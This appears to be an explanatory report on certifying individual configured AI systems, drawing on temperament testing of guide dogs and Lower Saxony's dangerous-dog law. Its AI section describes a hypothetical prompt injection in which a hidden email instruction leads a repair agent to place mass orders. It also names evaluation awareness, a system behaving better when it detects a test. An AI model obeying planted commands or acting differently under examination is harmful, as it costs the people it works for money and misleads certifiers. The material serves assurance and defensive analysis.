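# Certifying individual AI systems for specific uses: lessons from temperament testing of working animals

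## Background: approving a type, certifying an individual, and judging a test

Certification is a formal judgment, by a body that others have reason to trust, that a person, product or system meets a stated standard. In artificial intelligence (AI), most such judgments concern types: an AI model, a kind of product, or the procedures of the company behind it. Individual certification would cover one AI system, set up exactly as it will run, for one use. Guide dog schools and police forces already judge individual animals this way. They usually use a temperament test, in which an observer scores an animal's reactions to a standard set of situations to infer lasting tendencies in its behavior. Research on how well these tests work gives some idea of how useful a similar certificate for AI would be.

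A certificate involves an issuer, who examines and signs, a holder, and people who rely on the signature because they cannot do the examining themselves. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) gives surgeons operating on unconscious patients, other drivers on the highway and chainsaws as examples of people and tools that can do harm and that society licenses or certifies. The paper adds that certificates for tools hold only within designated parameters and under proper care. A certificate's operating envelope is the set of tasks, users, places and limits within which it holds.

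The evidence behind a certificate varies widely. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (2021) describes three approaches for AI: numerical bounds on performance, such as the accuracy of object detection; a qualitative judgment that the output helps a person decide; and documentation of use. Certifiers also make mistakes, and some have a motive to be lax. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), warned of a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers grant certificates to systems that do not meet the requirements. This harms people who trust those certificates and devalues the valid ones. The unit's remedies include grievance procedures and the removal of certifiers that perform poorly.

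### A car model and a driver

Cars and drivers are approved in different ways. Under type approval, the system used for cars in Europe and many other countries, an authority tests a few sample vehicles of a new model for things such as braking, lighting and crash protection, then lets the manufacturer sell every car it builds to that design. The cars that customers buy are not crash-tested themselves, because each should be a close copy of the ones that were. This is class-level approval, which means permission for a whole type based on evidence about that type.

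Individual certification is a finding that one particular person, animal or AI system is fit for a stated use. A driving test is a familiar example. The examiner watches one candidate deal with junctions and parking, then passes or fails that person, giving no credit for belonging to a group that mostly drives well. The license applies only to that person and to certain kinds of vehicle. It may require the driver to wear glasses, and the authority can suspend it.

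*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) considered whether to treat AI as software or as an operator, like the people who run a power plant. Operators qualify by passing tests and accumulating hours of experience, and their employers continue to monitor their fitness for duty. The paper called the operator route promising but not a near-term solution, because existing rules assume the operator is human. It judged software standards the better fit. The question is more relevant now because AI systems have since taken on much more of the work that operators and clerks do.

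The stated use matters as much as the individual. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, a paper mainly about military AI, Wood (2026) imagines a highly lethal drone in two settings. A regular army unit fighting a comparable enemy may find it trustworthy because it kills capably and reliably, while a humanitarian peacekeeping force may find the same drone deeply untrustworthy.

### A guide dog's path

Testing begins before a guide dog is born. The most common breeds are Labrador Retrievers, Golden Retrievers and German Shepherd Dogs, according to the American Kennel Club's *Service Dog Training 101*. It also describes how Canine Companions, a charity that breeds service dogs, checks each candidate's temperament, trainability, health, littermates and the breeding record of both parents. *Assistance and therapy dog considerations*, from the American Animal Hospital Association (AAHA), lists screening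 of joints, eyes and heart, genetic tests, and temperament evaluations at specified times as the dog grows up. Volunteer households often raise the puppies, which then go to the school for formal training. The American Kennel Club says that service dogs in general need at least two years of training and cost an average of $20,000 to $30,000 to breed, raise and train. It also cautions that temperament evaluations "offer no guarantees." They weed out the obviously inappropriate dogs, but others prove unsuitable only after much time and money has been spent on them. The school then matches the dog with a blind person and trains the two together. In some places an outside examiner tests the pair. One form used in British Columbia, Obedience Unleashed Dog Training's *BC Guide Dog and Service Dog Assessment*, records the handler's name, the dog's microchip or tattoo number, and the time and place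 of the test. It grades tasks as pass or fail, starting with whether the dog waits calmly in the vehicle until the handler releases it. Schools usually keep in touch with the pair during the working years and retire the dog when age, illness or a change in behavior makes it unsafe.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer sets the numbers inside it, called weights, by training it on data rather than by writing rules for its behavior. A language model takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Most products pick each fragment partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers.

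Few people use a model on its own. A company that deploys one usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation ("answer only questions about train tickets," for example). It may also connect tools, which are outside programs the model can use, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model outputs an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or it reaches a limit. Memory carries information from one session to the next. Permissions determine what the agent may read, change or spend, and safeguards, such as filters and human approval, catch some problems.

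The configured system is all of this together, as deployed. Two railways could license the same model version and deploy quite different systems, one an assistant that looks up timetables and the other an agent that can charge a customer's card. A certificate for the first would be little evidence about the second. Later giving the first railway's assistant access to payments would be a material change, meaning one large enough to require a new assessment. Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it may be in a test, is a further complication. A system that behaves better when it detects an examiner can pass even if its ordinary behavior does not meet the standard for certification.

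### Reliability, validity and base rates

Suppose an examiner suddenly opens an umbrella in front of a young dog and scores its reaction from 1 (calm) to 5 (panic). Before anyone acts on the score, they should know whether the dog would get the same score again. Test-retest reliability is how closely a subject's scores match when it is tested twice, and inter-rater reliability is how closely different observers' scores for the same subject match. A test can have high inter-rater reliability but low test-retest reliability. For example, three observers watching one video may all give the dog a 4, but the dog may ignore the umbrella a week later.

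A test can give repeatable scores and still lack construct validity, which means that it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. A reaction to the umbrella might reflect general fearfulness, a dislike of umbrellas, or tension in the person holding the leash. Construct validity is harder to establish when the trait has a broad label. Wood, following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, divides trust into four parts (reliable, capable, sincere and ethical) and points out that a weapons system could find and hit vehicles very reliably while taking no account of nearby civilians. A single "trustworthiness" score for that system would hide its disregard for civilians, which is what people most need to know.

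Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later behavior in the real setting. It is the property that matters most for a certificate, and it depends partly on reliability, because a score that is mostly noise cannot forecast anything well. When the test and the outcome each have two possible values, a two-by-two table contains everything needed to assess predictive validity. The invented figures below describe 1,000 dogs that all go on to work regardless of their test results. "Positive" means that the test marks a dog as unfit.

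| | Proves unfit at work | Proves fit at work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked unfit (positive) | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed (negative) | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly unfit dogs that the test marks as unfit, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly fit dogs that the test passes, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Both are calculated from dogs whose true fitness is known, but a person who holds a certificate has only the test result and needs to know how likely it is to be correct. The two predictive values measure this. The positive predictive value is the share of dogs marked unfit that are truly unfit, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the share of dogs passed that are truly fit, here 810 of 830, or about 98%.

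So more than half of the dogs that this fairly good test rejects would have worked well. The reason is the base rate, the share of the tested population that has the trait in question, which here is 10%. There are nine fit dogs for every unfit one, and even a small error rate among so many produces a lot of false alarms. With base rate *b*, the relation is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

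If half of the dogs were unfit, the same test with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of 89% and a negative predictive value of only 82%. A test that predicts well in one population can therefore predict less well in another.

The 98% also overstates how much the test contributes. A school that passed every dog without testing would be right 90% of the time. Testing cuts the share of unfit dogs among those passed from 10% to 2.4%, which is worth having, but most of the 98% comes from the quality of the dogs. The effect is stronger when failures are rarer. If one dog in a hundred were dangerous, the same test would have a negative predictive value of 99.8%, compared with 99% for no test at all, and about 93% of the dogs it flagged would be safe.

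A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on which result a study calls positive. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit counts a pass as positive, so it calls a wrongly granted certificate a false positive. The table above counts a fail as positive, so the same mistake is a false negative. If "positive" meant "fit" in the table, sensitivity would become 90% and specificity 80%, and the two predictive values would swap. A school that trusts its test never sends the rejected dogs to work, so nobody learns how many would have succeeded, and the top row of the table stays partly blank. The bottom row depends on a failure record, which documents the withdrawals, incidents and errors of subjects after they passed.

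### Comparing machines with animals

Writers on robot ethics were comparing robots with guide dogs by 2006. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) suggested that domesticated dogs are a kind of technology, shaped from nature to serve human purposes, yet people praise a guide dog as well as its trainer. Sullins thought some robots were already more like guide dogs than hammers.

Lawyers and engineers have drawn on the law governing animals to propose rules for robots. Schaerer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for negligent supervision, much as the owner of a domesticated animal is. In *Liability in Robotics*, Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues (2010) then distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones and suggested that bans or restrictions might be appropriate for the dangerous ones, by analogy with dangerous dogs.

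*Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust* (Billings, Schaefer and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Army's research laboratory, reviewed studies of trust between people and animals because studies of trust in robots were scarce. The search found 166 articles, most of them irrelevant, and the final set was 21 articles and a book chapter. Many of the factors that affect trust in animals overlapped with those the team had already identified for robots. The evidence is thin, though, since most of the literature concerned pets and riding horses, and trust was often a secondary measure. The report may be more useful for its account of what trusting an animal involves, which is knowing how the animal will respond and trusting one's own reading of its behavior. A rider relies on a trained horse while knowing that it may bolt.

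The best-known version is *The New Breed*, a book by Kate Darling (2022), a robot ethicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She argues that comparing robots with people feeds fears of replacement, while comparing them with animals draws on our long history of working with autonomous, sometimes unpredictable partners whose skills differ from ours. She does not claim that robots and animals are the same. Wood has recently applied the idea to opaque AI in medicine and war, and wants the people in charge of such systems to think of themselves as "handlers" rather than users, partly to keep human responsibility traceable.

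These writers mostly discuss blame, trust and moral standing. In a neighboring field, *AI Evaluation* (2014) considered whether tests of animal cognition could be used on machines. It found that their use of rewards and their lower range of difficulty would help, but that many obstacles to applying them directly remained. Those tests measure ability rather than temperament. No AI certification scheme appears to be explicitly modeled on animal temperament tests, so the comparison has to draw on two separate literatures, one on the behavior of dogs and horses and the other on the assurance of AI systems.

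LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, including "animal", warns that an analogy can suggest traits that a technology lacks and hide ones that it has. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio made the fullest case against the animal analogy in a 2018 paper, "Why robots should not be treated like animals." They mainly argue that nothing about the moral status of animals carries over to robots, because animals are sentient and can suffer, whereas robots are machines and cannot. They agree that makers and owners should be liable for the harm robots do, but they think the law of manufactured products can establish this without a comparison to animals. In their view, an animal's owner trains a creature that nature supplied, whereas robots are made entirely by humans, who fully understand the circuitry and write the instructions.

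The philosopher John Danaher replied in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He thinks the claim about sentience is asserted more than argued. In his view, behavior is the best evidence of sentience in both animals and robots, since nobody has direct access to another being's experience. He also doubts the contrast between natural and made, because breeders have shaped domestic animals over many generations. People don't have complete knowledge of robots, he argues, because large teams build them from parts they did not design, and some of the software is opaque even to experts. The question of control is subtler, because how much control we demand over a thing depends partly on its moral status. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by radio, through electrodes in its brain, yet the law does not require owners to fit their animals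 with such devices, probably because people would think it cruel.

Danaher has the stronger argument about knowledge, at least for current AI. A language model's behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers, and nobody can determine it with confidence by inspecting the weights. This is the reason to test such a system by watching what it does, as one would test a dog, and it applies whether or not the system can suffer.

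Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, raises a related objection that is harder to dismiss. Responding to Sullins, Balogh argues that a dog has dispositions that precede human intervention, which training can temper but never erase, while a machine's "nature" is made by humans from the start. Balogh is writing about moral responsibility, but the point also applies to testing. In a temperament test, the examiner infers a lasting tendency from a few reactions. With a dog, the examiner has some biological grounds for expecting a tendency to exist and to last, because the dog will have the same body and brain the next day. An examiner of an AI system lacks those grounds. The developer can replace the model overnight, and a few new lines in the system prompt may change how the system behaves, so the examiner would have to show that the tendency persists, and for which configuration.

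## Breed and individual in dogs, model and configured system in AI

Type approval works for cars because two cars of the same model brake in nearly the same distance. Dogs of the same breed are less alike. Two Labradors may react differently to a stranger at the door, and someone who knows only their breed has to guess which one will bark. Geneticists have measured how accurately breed predicts a dog's behavior.

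### How much breed predicts

Morrill, Hekman and colleagues, in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (2022), surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, about half of them purebred, and analyzed the DNA of 2,155 of the dogs. They asked owners about traits such as howling, retrieving and behavior toward strangers, and used the answers to derive eight scales, including sociability with people, responsiveness to commands, and how readily a dog reacts to something frightening or annoying. Among purebred dogs, breed explained an average of 9% of the variation in behavior, ranging from 3% to 25% depending on the trait. It explained about five times as much of the variation in the physical traits that characterize breeds.

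The effect of breed explaining 9% of the variance is easier to judge as a reduction in prediction error. Someone who guesses that every dog is average has a typical error of one standard deviation. Guessing the average for the dog's breed instead leaves 91% of the variance. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the typical error shrinks to √0.91, or about 95%, of its former size. Even for the trait with the largest breed effect, it shrinks by only about 14%.

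Knowing a dog's breed still helps predict some traits. Owners' ratings place 40% of golden retrievers in the most sociable quarter of dogs, compared with 22% of mixed-breed dogs. Someone who wants a very sociable pet is therefore more likely to find one among golden retrievers, though most golden retrievers fall outside that quarter. Morrill and colleagues found that breed was almost uninformative about how easily a dog reacts to provocation, the scale closest to the concerns of dangerous-dog laws.

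Genetic differences explained over a quarter of the variation in most behavioral traits, and about two thirds of the variation in sociability with people. Much of that genetic variation lies within breeds, so two purebred dogs of the same breed can inherit quite different tendencies.

A breed's reputation may also influence how owners describe their dogs. The researchers checked for this with mutts that had less than 45% of their ancestry from any one breed, because people can rarely tell what such dogs descend from. In an online exercise with more than 26,000 participants, the guesses covered only about 21% of a dog's ancestry on average. Breed ancestry explained about 9% of the variation in these mutts too, so the effect is small but does not seem to come from reputation alone.

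In *Breed, Behavior, and Mutt Genomics*, her summary of the study, Hekman cautioned that a small breed effect does not make careful breeding pointless. A "Labrador" in the survey could come from a field, show, pet or assistance line, and she would expect those lines to behave differently. Other studies support her expectation. *Differences in Trait Impulsivity Indicate Diversification of Dog Breeds* compared 716 border collies and 445 Labradors and found that show and working lines differed more in impulsivity than the two breeds did, although the effects were small. Duffy and Serpell (2008) found that English Springer Spaniels from show lines were more aggressive toward people than those from field lines, whereas Labradors from field lines were more aggressive toward their owners than those from show lines.

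A guide dog school that has bred its own dogs for generations is therefore working with a narrower class than "Labrador", and probably a more informative one. What these schools do fits Hekman's practical conclusion that breed can narrow the search for a dog with a particular trait, but people still have to assess each dog to know what it is like.

### Breed lists and individual tests

Legislators have often relied on breed. After dogs attacked and killed children, many European countries rushed to ban breeds they saw as dangerous. Britain drafted and passed its law in two days, according to *The Creation of a Systematic Framework to Assess Dog Laws* (2025), and critics have since called it ineffective. Such bans reject a whole class of dogs before anyone has assessed the individual animal.

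The German state of Lower Saxony also started with a list of breeds, but it allowed exemptions for individual dogs. According to Schalke (2024) in *Aggression and Dogs*, a state ruling of July 2000 restricted 14 breeds, including Rottweilers, Dobermans and several bull terriers. An owner could get an exemption if the dog passed a temperament test given by veterinary behaviorists in Hannover. The dog went through 35 situations, 21 of them involving people, and examiners scored each reaction from 1 (no aggression) to 7 (a bite without warning, after which the dog took more than ten minutes to calm down).

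The American Veterinary Society of Animal Behavior (2014) reported that 95% of the 415 restricted-breed dogs in this program reacted appropriately. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ordinary family dogs would do. In 2008, Stefanie Ott, Esther Schalke and two colleagues published a comparison with 70 golden retrievers that had taken the same test. They found no significant difference between the golden retrievers and the restricted breeds in how often they showed aggression in inappropriate situations.

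The result counts against the breed list, but less heavily than the list's critics often suggest. A 5% failure rate among 415 dogs is about 21 dogs. If one of the 70 golden retrievers had failed, their rate would have been 1.4%, and the difference would still not have been significant on a standard statistical test. A sample of 70 is too small to rule out a threefold difference in something so uncommon. Also, owners volunteered the golden retrievers, and probably favored dogs they trusted, while the law required the other dogs to attend. The most aggressive dogs of the restricted breeds may never have been tested if their owners gave them up or hid them.

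An anonymous and openly partisan blogger (sruv-pitbulls, 2012) objected to the test itself, arguing that the Hannover version had dropped known triggers from an older test, such as taking away the food bowl, and had left out aggression between dogs. The second complaint does not fit the later official procedure, because the Lower Saxony agriculture ministry's test manual, *Wesenstest für Hunde* (2003), required two other dogs, one male and one female. The complaint about the food bowl is harder to dismiss, because an owner can learn little from a pass about situations that the test omits.

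*Comparison of behavioural tendencies between “dangerous dogs” and other domestic dog breeds* (Hammond, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar result by a different method. Dog owners in Britain and Ireland filled in questionnaires on their dogs' impulsivity and sensitivity to pleasant and unpleasant events. The 506 dogs of breeds restricted in at least one country did not differ significantly from 1,339 other dogs on the scale most relevant to aggression, and scores varied widely within every breed. However, the restricted group consisted largely of German Shepherds, Staffordshire Bull Terriers, Akitas and Rottweilers, and included only three dogs of the pit bull type, so the study provides little evidence about the dogs that British law bans.

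Lower Saxony eventually dropped its list. The 2003 manual still listed four types as presumed dangerous, including pit bulls, and made passing the test one condition of a permit to keep them. Under the current law, the *Niedersächsisches Gesetz über das Halten von Hunden (NHundG)* (2011), the local authority investigates when it hears that a particular dog has bitten someone or shown unusual aggression, and may declare that dog dangerous. The dog must then wear a leash and muzzle outside secure property, and the owner must apply for a permit or give the dog up. LAVES's *Niedersächsisches Gesetz über das Halten von Hunden (NHundG) Frage/Antwort-Katalog* (2020), a set of official answers from the state's consumer protection office, explains that research, including Hannover's, does not justify classing dogs as dangerous by breed.

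The permit closely resembles an individual certificate. The dog must pass the temperament test, and the owner must pass a practical examination with that dog and meet standards of reliability and personal fitness. The authority can issue the permit for a limited time, attach conditions and reserve the right to revoke it. Only the owner, or a person with a separate certificate, may walk the dog. If the dog did well on the test, the authority can lift all or part of the leash requirement.

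Britain's ban and Lower Saxony's old list and present law differ mainly in what triggers an individual assessment. Under the ban, breed decides the outcome, while the old list required a test for dogs of certain breeds. The present law requires an assessment only when there is evidence about a particular dog. This spares thousands of harmless dogs an examination, but the evidence often comes only after somebody has been hurt.

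### The case for class rules

Class rules can still be reasonable despite the evidence on breed. North Rhine-Westphalia's *Verwaltungsvorschriften zum Landeshundegesetz* (2004), the guidance for the dog law of a neighboring German state, presumes that certain breeds are potentially more dangerous because of their build, weight, bite force and muscle strength. It states that this is no judgment on how dangerous any individual dog is. The presumption concerns how much damage an attack would do as well as how likely an attack is. Breed is a fairly good guide to the potential damage, since it predicts a dog's body much better than its behavior. The guidance also cites a low inhibition against biting and a will to injure, for which the evidence is much weaker.

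Class membership can also matter more for rare, extreme behavior than for ordinary behavior. Suppose two equally common breeds differ in average aggressiveness by half a standard deviation, and scores within each breed are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Breed then explains only about 6% of the variation in aggressiveness. The more aggressive breed has about twice as many dogs above a threshold one standard deviation above the calmer breed's average, and 4.6 times as many above a threshold three standard deviations above it (0.62% against 0.135%). A legislator who cares only about the worst attacks could reasonably consider that larger ratio. But more than 99% of dogs in the more aggressive breed would never cross the higher threshold, and a ban on the breed would remove those dogs too.

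Real breeds may well differ in this way on some traits. Hammond and colleagues cite earlier research that put the heritability of aggression toward strangers across breeds at 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. A comparison of breeds can show a clear genetic pattern even when individual dogs vary widely around their breed's average.

Individual testing also takes a lot of time and people. The Lower Saxony procedure lasts 50 to 60 minutes per dog and needs a specially qualified veterinarian, a helper, four more people, two other dogs and someone to film. A breed list seems to take much less work, though the difference shrinks when officials have to decide whether the list covers a mixed-breed dog. The exercise in guessing the breeds of mixed-breed dogs suggests that officials who go by appearance will often be wrong.

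The last argument for class rules is that the individual test may be poor. Hekman describes behavioral assessments as snapshots of a single day and says that researchers who check them commonly find them invalid. Lower Saxony's agriculture ministry concedes that its test cannot recreate every relevant situation a dog will meet in the following years. If the test misses many dangerous dogs, an exemption gives those dogs a certificate without making them any safer. The choice between a breed list and an individual test therefore depends heavily on how accurate the tests are.

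These arguments support class rules where a single failure would be intolerable and the class is a good guide to the source of the danger. In dogs, that source is more likely to be size and strength than temper. Breed predicts how a particular dog will react too weakly to replace an examination, although it can help decide which dogs to examine first.

### What counts as an individual AI system

The closest thing AI has to a breed is a model family, a series of models that a developer sells under one name. The name can be a poor guide to behavior because the developer can change the training between versions, and two models in the same family may then act quite differently in the same situation.

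If one version in a model family broke the rules of a test in 30% of trials and its successor did so in 2%, a buyer who judged either version by the other's record would misjudge its failure rate by a factor of 15. A buyer cannot tell from the family name whether two versions differ this much, so each version needs its own test.

Two copies of a model version have identical weights, whereas two puppies from one litter share only part of their genes. The copies' answers can still differ by chance, but with the same settings and input, the odds of each answer are the same, so testing one copy is as good as testing another. There is therefore no individual to certify at the level of the model. The remaining differences come from what each company builds around it.

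AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives a detailed list of what that includes. AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wrote it in reply to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Its list for an AI agent covers:

- the model and its exact version;
- the system prompt, other instructions and safety filters;
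- the documents and databases that the agent can search, and anything it keeps in memory;
- tools, connected systems and the ability to run code;
- the accounts and passwords it uses, and what they permit;
- other agents to which it can pass work;
- the points at which a person must approve an action;
- limits on money, time, speed and volume;
- monitoring, and the means of stopping the agent and recovering from errors;
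- the setting in which it runs, including outside suppliers.

AIUC argues that an assessment of the model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled." The company has its own assurance standard, so it stands to gain if regulators agree. Its argument is still sound, as a hypothetical case can show.

Suppose a company that manages rented apartments receives hundreds of emails a day about leaking taps and broken heaters. It uses one model version for two jobs.

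| Part | Email summarizer | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same version | Same version |
| Instructions | Summarize each email for the staff | Decide what repair is needed and order it |
| Information | The email alone | All tenants' addresses and repair histories |
| Tools | None | Contractor booking and payment |
| Human approval | Staff read every summary before acting | None for orders up to $400 |
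| Speed limit | None | 30 orders an hour |
| Monitoring | Continuous, as staff read | Staff review the orders at 8 a.m. |

Suppose somebody sends an email with a hidden instruction to order repairs for every apartment, and both systems follow the instruction. Prompt injection means planting text that a model treats as a command. The summarizer produces a strange summary, which an employee deletes. The repair agent starts ordering repairs. If the email arrives at 6 p.m., the agent has 14 hours before anyone checks, enough time to place 420 orders worth up to $168,000.

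The model made the same mistake in both jobs, but the size of the loss depended on the tools, the spending limit, the speed and the 14-hour gap, none of which a test of the model would have examined. Capping each night's orders at $5,000 would have cut the possible loss by 97% without changing the model. AIUC recommends recording these quantities for agents in finance, including the value and speed of the transactions they can make and the time people need to detect and reverse an error. The two sets of instructions might also change how often the model obeys a planted command, so an examiner could not assume that it makes mistakes at the same rate in both jobs.

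For certification, the individual is a configuration. A thousand running copies of the repair agent with the same parts and permissions count as one individual, while one model doing two jobs counts as two individuals. In everyday speech, by contrast, people tend to treat each conversation or running program as a separate AI.

Memory complicates the definition. Two repair agents may start out identical, but if each keeps notes on its own tenants and contractors, they will gradually become different systems, somewhat like littermates in different homes. An issuer could require the agents to run without lasting memory, restrict what they may store, or treat each one as a separate individual after a certain period. Even an unchanged copy may face different languages, different laws or more hostile emails in a new city, and the certificate would hold there only if its operating envelope included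 those conditions.

### One certificate and one fault for every copy

Unlike a dog's test result, which applies only to that dog, one certificate can cover many identical copies of a configured AI system. This removes much of the objection that individual testing is too expensive. If a thousand customers use the same system within the same limits, a $100,000 assessment costs $100 per copy.

Copying also allows far more thorough testing. An examiner can't startle the same dog 30,000 times, because the dog would tire, learn the routine or start to fear the examiner. Someone testing an AI system can give each trial to a fresh copy and pool the results. If the system fails at a rate *r* on independent trials, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *r* is 3/*n*. After 30,000 trials without a failure, an examiner can be fairly confident that the rate is below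 one in 10,000. Tests on 30,000 different dogs would show how common a failing is among dogs, but not which tendencies any one dog has. The calculation applies to AI only if the trials resemble the conditions in which the system will work, which is hard to ensure.

The drawback is that a fault the examiner misses is present in every copy. If a school certifies 1,000 dogs, each with an independent 1% chance of a dangerous fault that the test missed, about 10 of them will have one, and rarely more than 20. If a single AI system has the same 1% chance of a hidden fault and runs as 1,000 copies, the expected number of faulty copies is also 10, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. An insurer could plan for about 10 faulty dogs but would find the AI system much harder to cover, because premiums from the good years might not pay for the one disaster.

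The trigger determines whether all the copies fail at once. A fault that appears only with an unusual combination of requests would produce scattered incidents over months or years. A date, a common type of document or a change at a shared supplier could make every copy fail on the same day. An attacker who finds a planted command that works on one copy can send it to all the others, whereas a trick that makes one guide dog bolt may not affect the next dog.

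For the same reason, copies of a model are poor safeguards for one another. Suppose the apartment company adds a second system to check the repair agent's orders, and each system misses 5% of bad orders. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of bad orders will get past both. If the checker uses the same model and has the same blind spot, the two may miss nearly the same orders, and the combined figure could stay close to 5%. A person, a different model or a fixed spending limit is more likely to catch what the first system missed.

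Some faults affect more than exact copies of a system. The email summarizer and the repair agent are different individuals for certification, but a weakness in the model they share could affect both, as could one in a shared database or in software that coordinates agents. AIUC therefore wants financial institutions and authorities to track how many firms or business lines rely on the same model, agent platform or data source. An issuer of certificates would need a similar list to find every certified system that contains a faulty part. Dog breeders use pedigrees in a similar way when an inherited disease turns up in a litter.

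Shared faults also make each incident more informative. In Lower Saxony, a bite leads to an investigation of one dog and reveals little about other dogs. An error by one copy of an AI system is evidence about every copy, if the report identifies the configuration. AIUC proposes that incident reports record the affected configuration, its suppliers, the source of the failure and the control that limited the damage. Waiting for the first incident, as Lower Saxony does, is riskier when a thousand copies already have the same fault, but a single report could be enough to stop all of them.

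Stopping them is also disruptive. When a school withdraws a guide dog, one person loses a guide. If an issuer suspended a certificate covering a thousand companies, the same work would halt at all of them at once, including those that had seen no problem. The issuer would therefore need to know in advance which companies could manage without the system and for how long.

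## How temperament tests for dogs and horses are built and scored

The designer of a temperament test first lists what the job demands and chooses the traits that matter for it. The designer then finds situations that should reveal those traits, defines the scores and trains people to give them.

### Choosing traits for a job

According to *Advancing Genetic Selection and Behavioral Genomics of Working Dogs* (Chen, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), a guide dog must lead at a steady pace in harness, steer around obstacles or stop at them, ignore food, smells and other dogs, and disobey unsafe commands. Most dogs that fail are able to learn these tasks. They usually fail because of fear, according to Trybocka (2022) in *Character assessment testing to test suitability for guide dogs*, and a dog that panics when a shop shutter closes can endanger its owner. Guide dog schools therefore pay close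 attention to how a dog reacts to noise, strange objects and unfamiliar surfaces, and how quickly it recovers from a fright.

Guiding Eyes for the Blind, a guide dog school in New York State, learned how much it matters which traits are scored. For a time around 2010, its breeding index included only one behavioral measure, whether a dog completed training. Excessive body sensitivity then became more common. Dogs with this trait slow down or freeze when a harness or other object touches them. Chen and colleagues explain that the measure favored dogs that were easy to control, many of which were unusually sensitive. The trend reversed after the school began scoring body sensitivity directly.

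A reaction that counts against a dog in one job can help it in another. Aggression disqualifies any assistance dog, but Brady, Cracknell and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability and Validity of Behavioural Tests*, point out that a military dog may need some aggression. Their review also linked enthusiasm for toys and chasing to success in police and detection work, but found no consistent link in guide dogs. A guide dog earns the top score for chasing if it shows no interest in birds or squirrels.

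Even among assistance dogs, the right temperament depends on the job. Hilby and McCue (2026) write in *Decoding the path to success* that a dog that dislikes wearing things can still alert a deaf person to sounds, because it can wear a small vest on its collar. A guide dog, however, must wear a harness. Hilby and McCue compared 678 dogs that had succeeded in eight jobs and found that guide dogs were the most likely to speed up under stress. They think trainers can manage a dog that speeds up more easily than one that stops responding. Some of their other estimates are too unstable to use. One implied that a one-point increase in fear of strangers raised a dog's odds of working with autistic children by 5,209%, and they call such results exploratory.

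### One guide dog's assessments

Guiding Eyes records its dogs' behavior on the Behavior Checklist, a score sheet with 52 items. James Serpell of the University of Pennsylvania developed it with The Seeing Eye, another American guide dog school, and Guiding Eyes led its later expansion. The checklist is now close to an industry standard. *Temporal consistency of behavior trait measurements in guide dogs* (Hilby, Rendahl and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,000 completed checklists from 109 organizations in an international registry.

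*GDBART Puppy Test in a room procedure* (2018), from the International Working Dog Breeding Association (IWDBA), describes a first assessment at seven to eight weeks, in a pen about 24 feet square. A handler puts the puppy down among several statues, including a rabbit and an alligator, and leaves it to explore for 90 seconds. The handler then returns, greets the puppy, gives it three treats and ignores it for ten seconds while the scorer watches for demanding barks. Next they walk past a fan, climb stairs, try a tunnel and cross a rubber mat and a plastic grate. A vacuum cleaner runs for five seconds. The puppy wears a small harness for half a minute, sees an umbrella open at least three feet away, and hears a can of rocks hit the floor behind it. Finally, the handler lifts it onto a box three feet high, checks its ears, mouth and feet, and pretends to take a blood sample. The session ends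 with play or petting and takes 12 to 18 minutes for most puppies.

Much of the information comes from how the puppy behaves after a fright. The handler repeats several of the events to see whether the puppy relaxes or gets worse the second time. The procedure also specifies how much help the handler gives. If a puppy refuses to pass the fan, the handler waits up to five seconds, tries again two feet farther away, and then crouches and calls. The team stops the whole test if the puppy shuts down or if continuing would be inhumane.

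Raters score 49 of the 52 items from 1 (severe) to 5 (absent), so a high score is good. *GD Bart Puppy Test* (West, 2023), a presentation by a behavior specialist at Guiding Eyes, gives the general meaning of each score. IWDBA's *Behavior Checklist Definitions* (2024) adds wording for every item, including time limits for the item on recovery after an exciting or stressful event.

| Score | General meaning | Time to recover |
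|---|---|---|
| 5, absent | Relaxed, with few or no signs of stress | Under 15 seconds |
| 4, very mild | Recovers very quickly, improves on repetition | 15 to 30 seconds |
| 3, mild | Brief loss of responsiveness, better with support | 30 seconds to 2 minutes |
| 2, moderate | Less responsive even with support, still stressed on repetition | 2 to 5 minutes |
| 1, severe | Recovers very slowly or not at all, usually worse on repetition | Over 5 minutes |

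Some items are less precise. For "lacks initiative," the definitions of the four lower scores differ only in the words "very mild," "mild," "moderate" and "severe," so the rater has to decide what those words mean. Time limits also vary between items. On the noise item, needing more than a minute to get used to a noise, despite support, is a sign of a severe reaction, while on the recovery item, recovering 90 seconds after a stressful event counts as mild.

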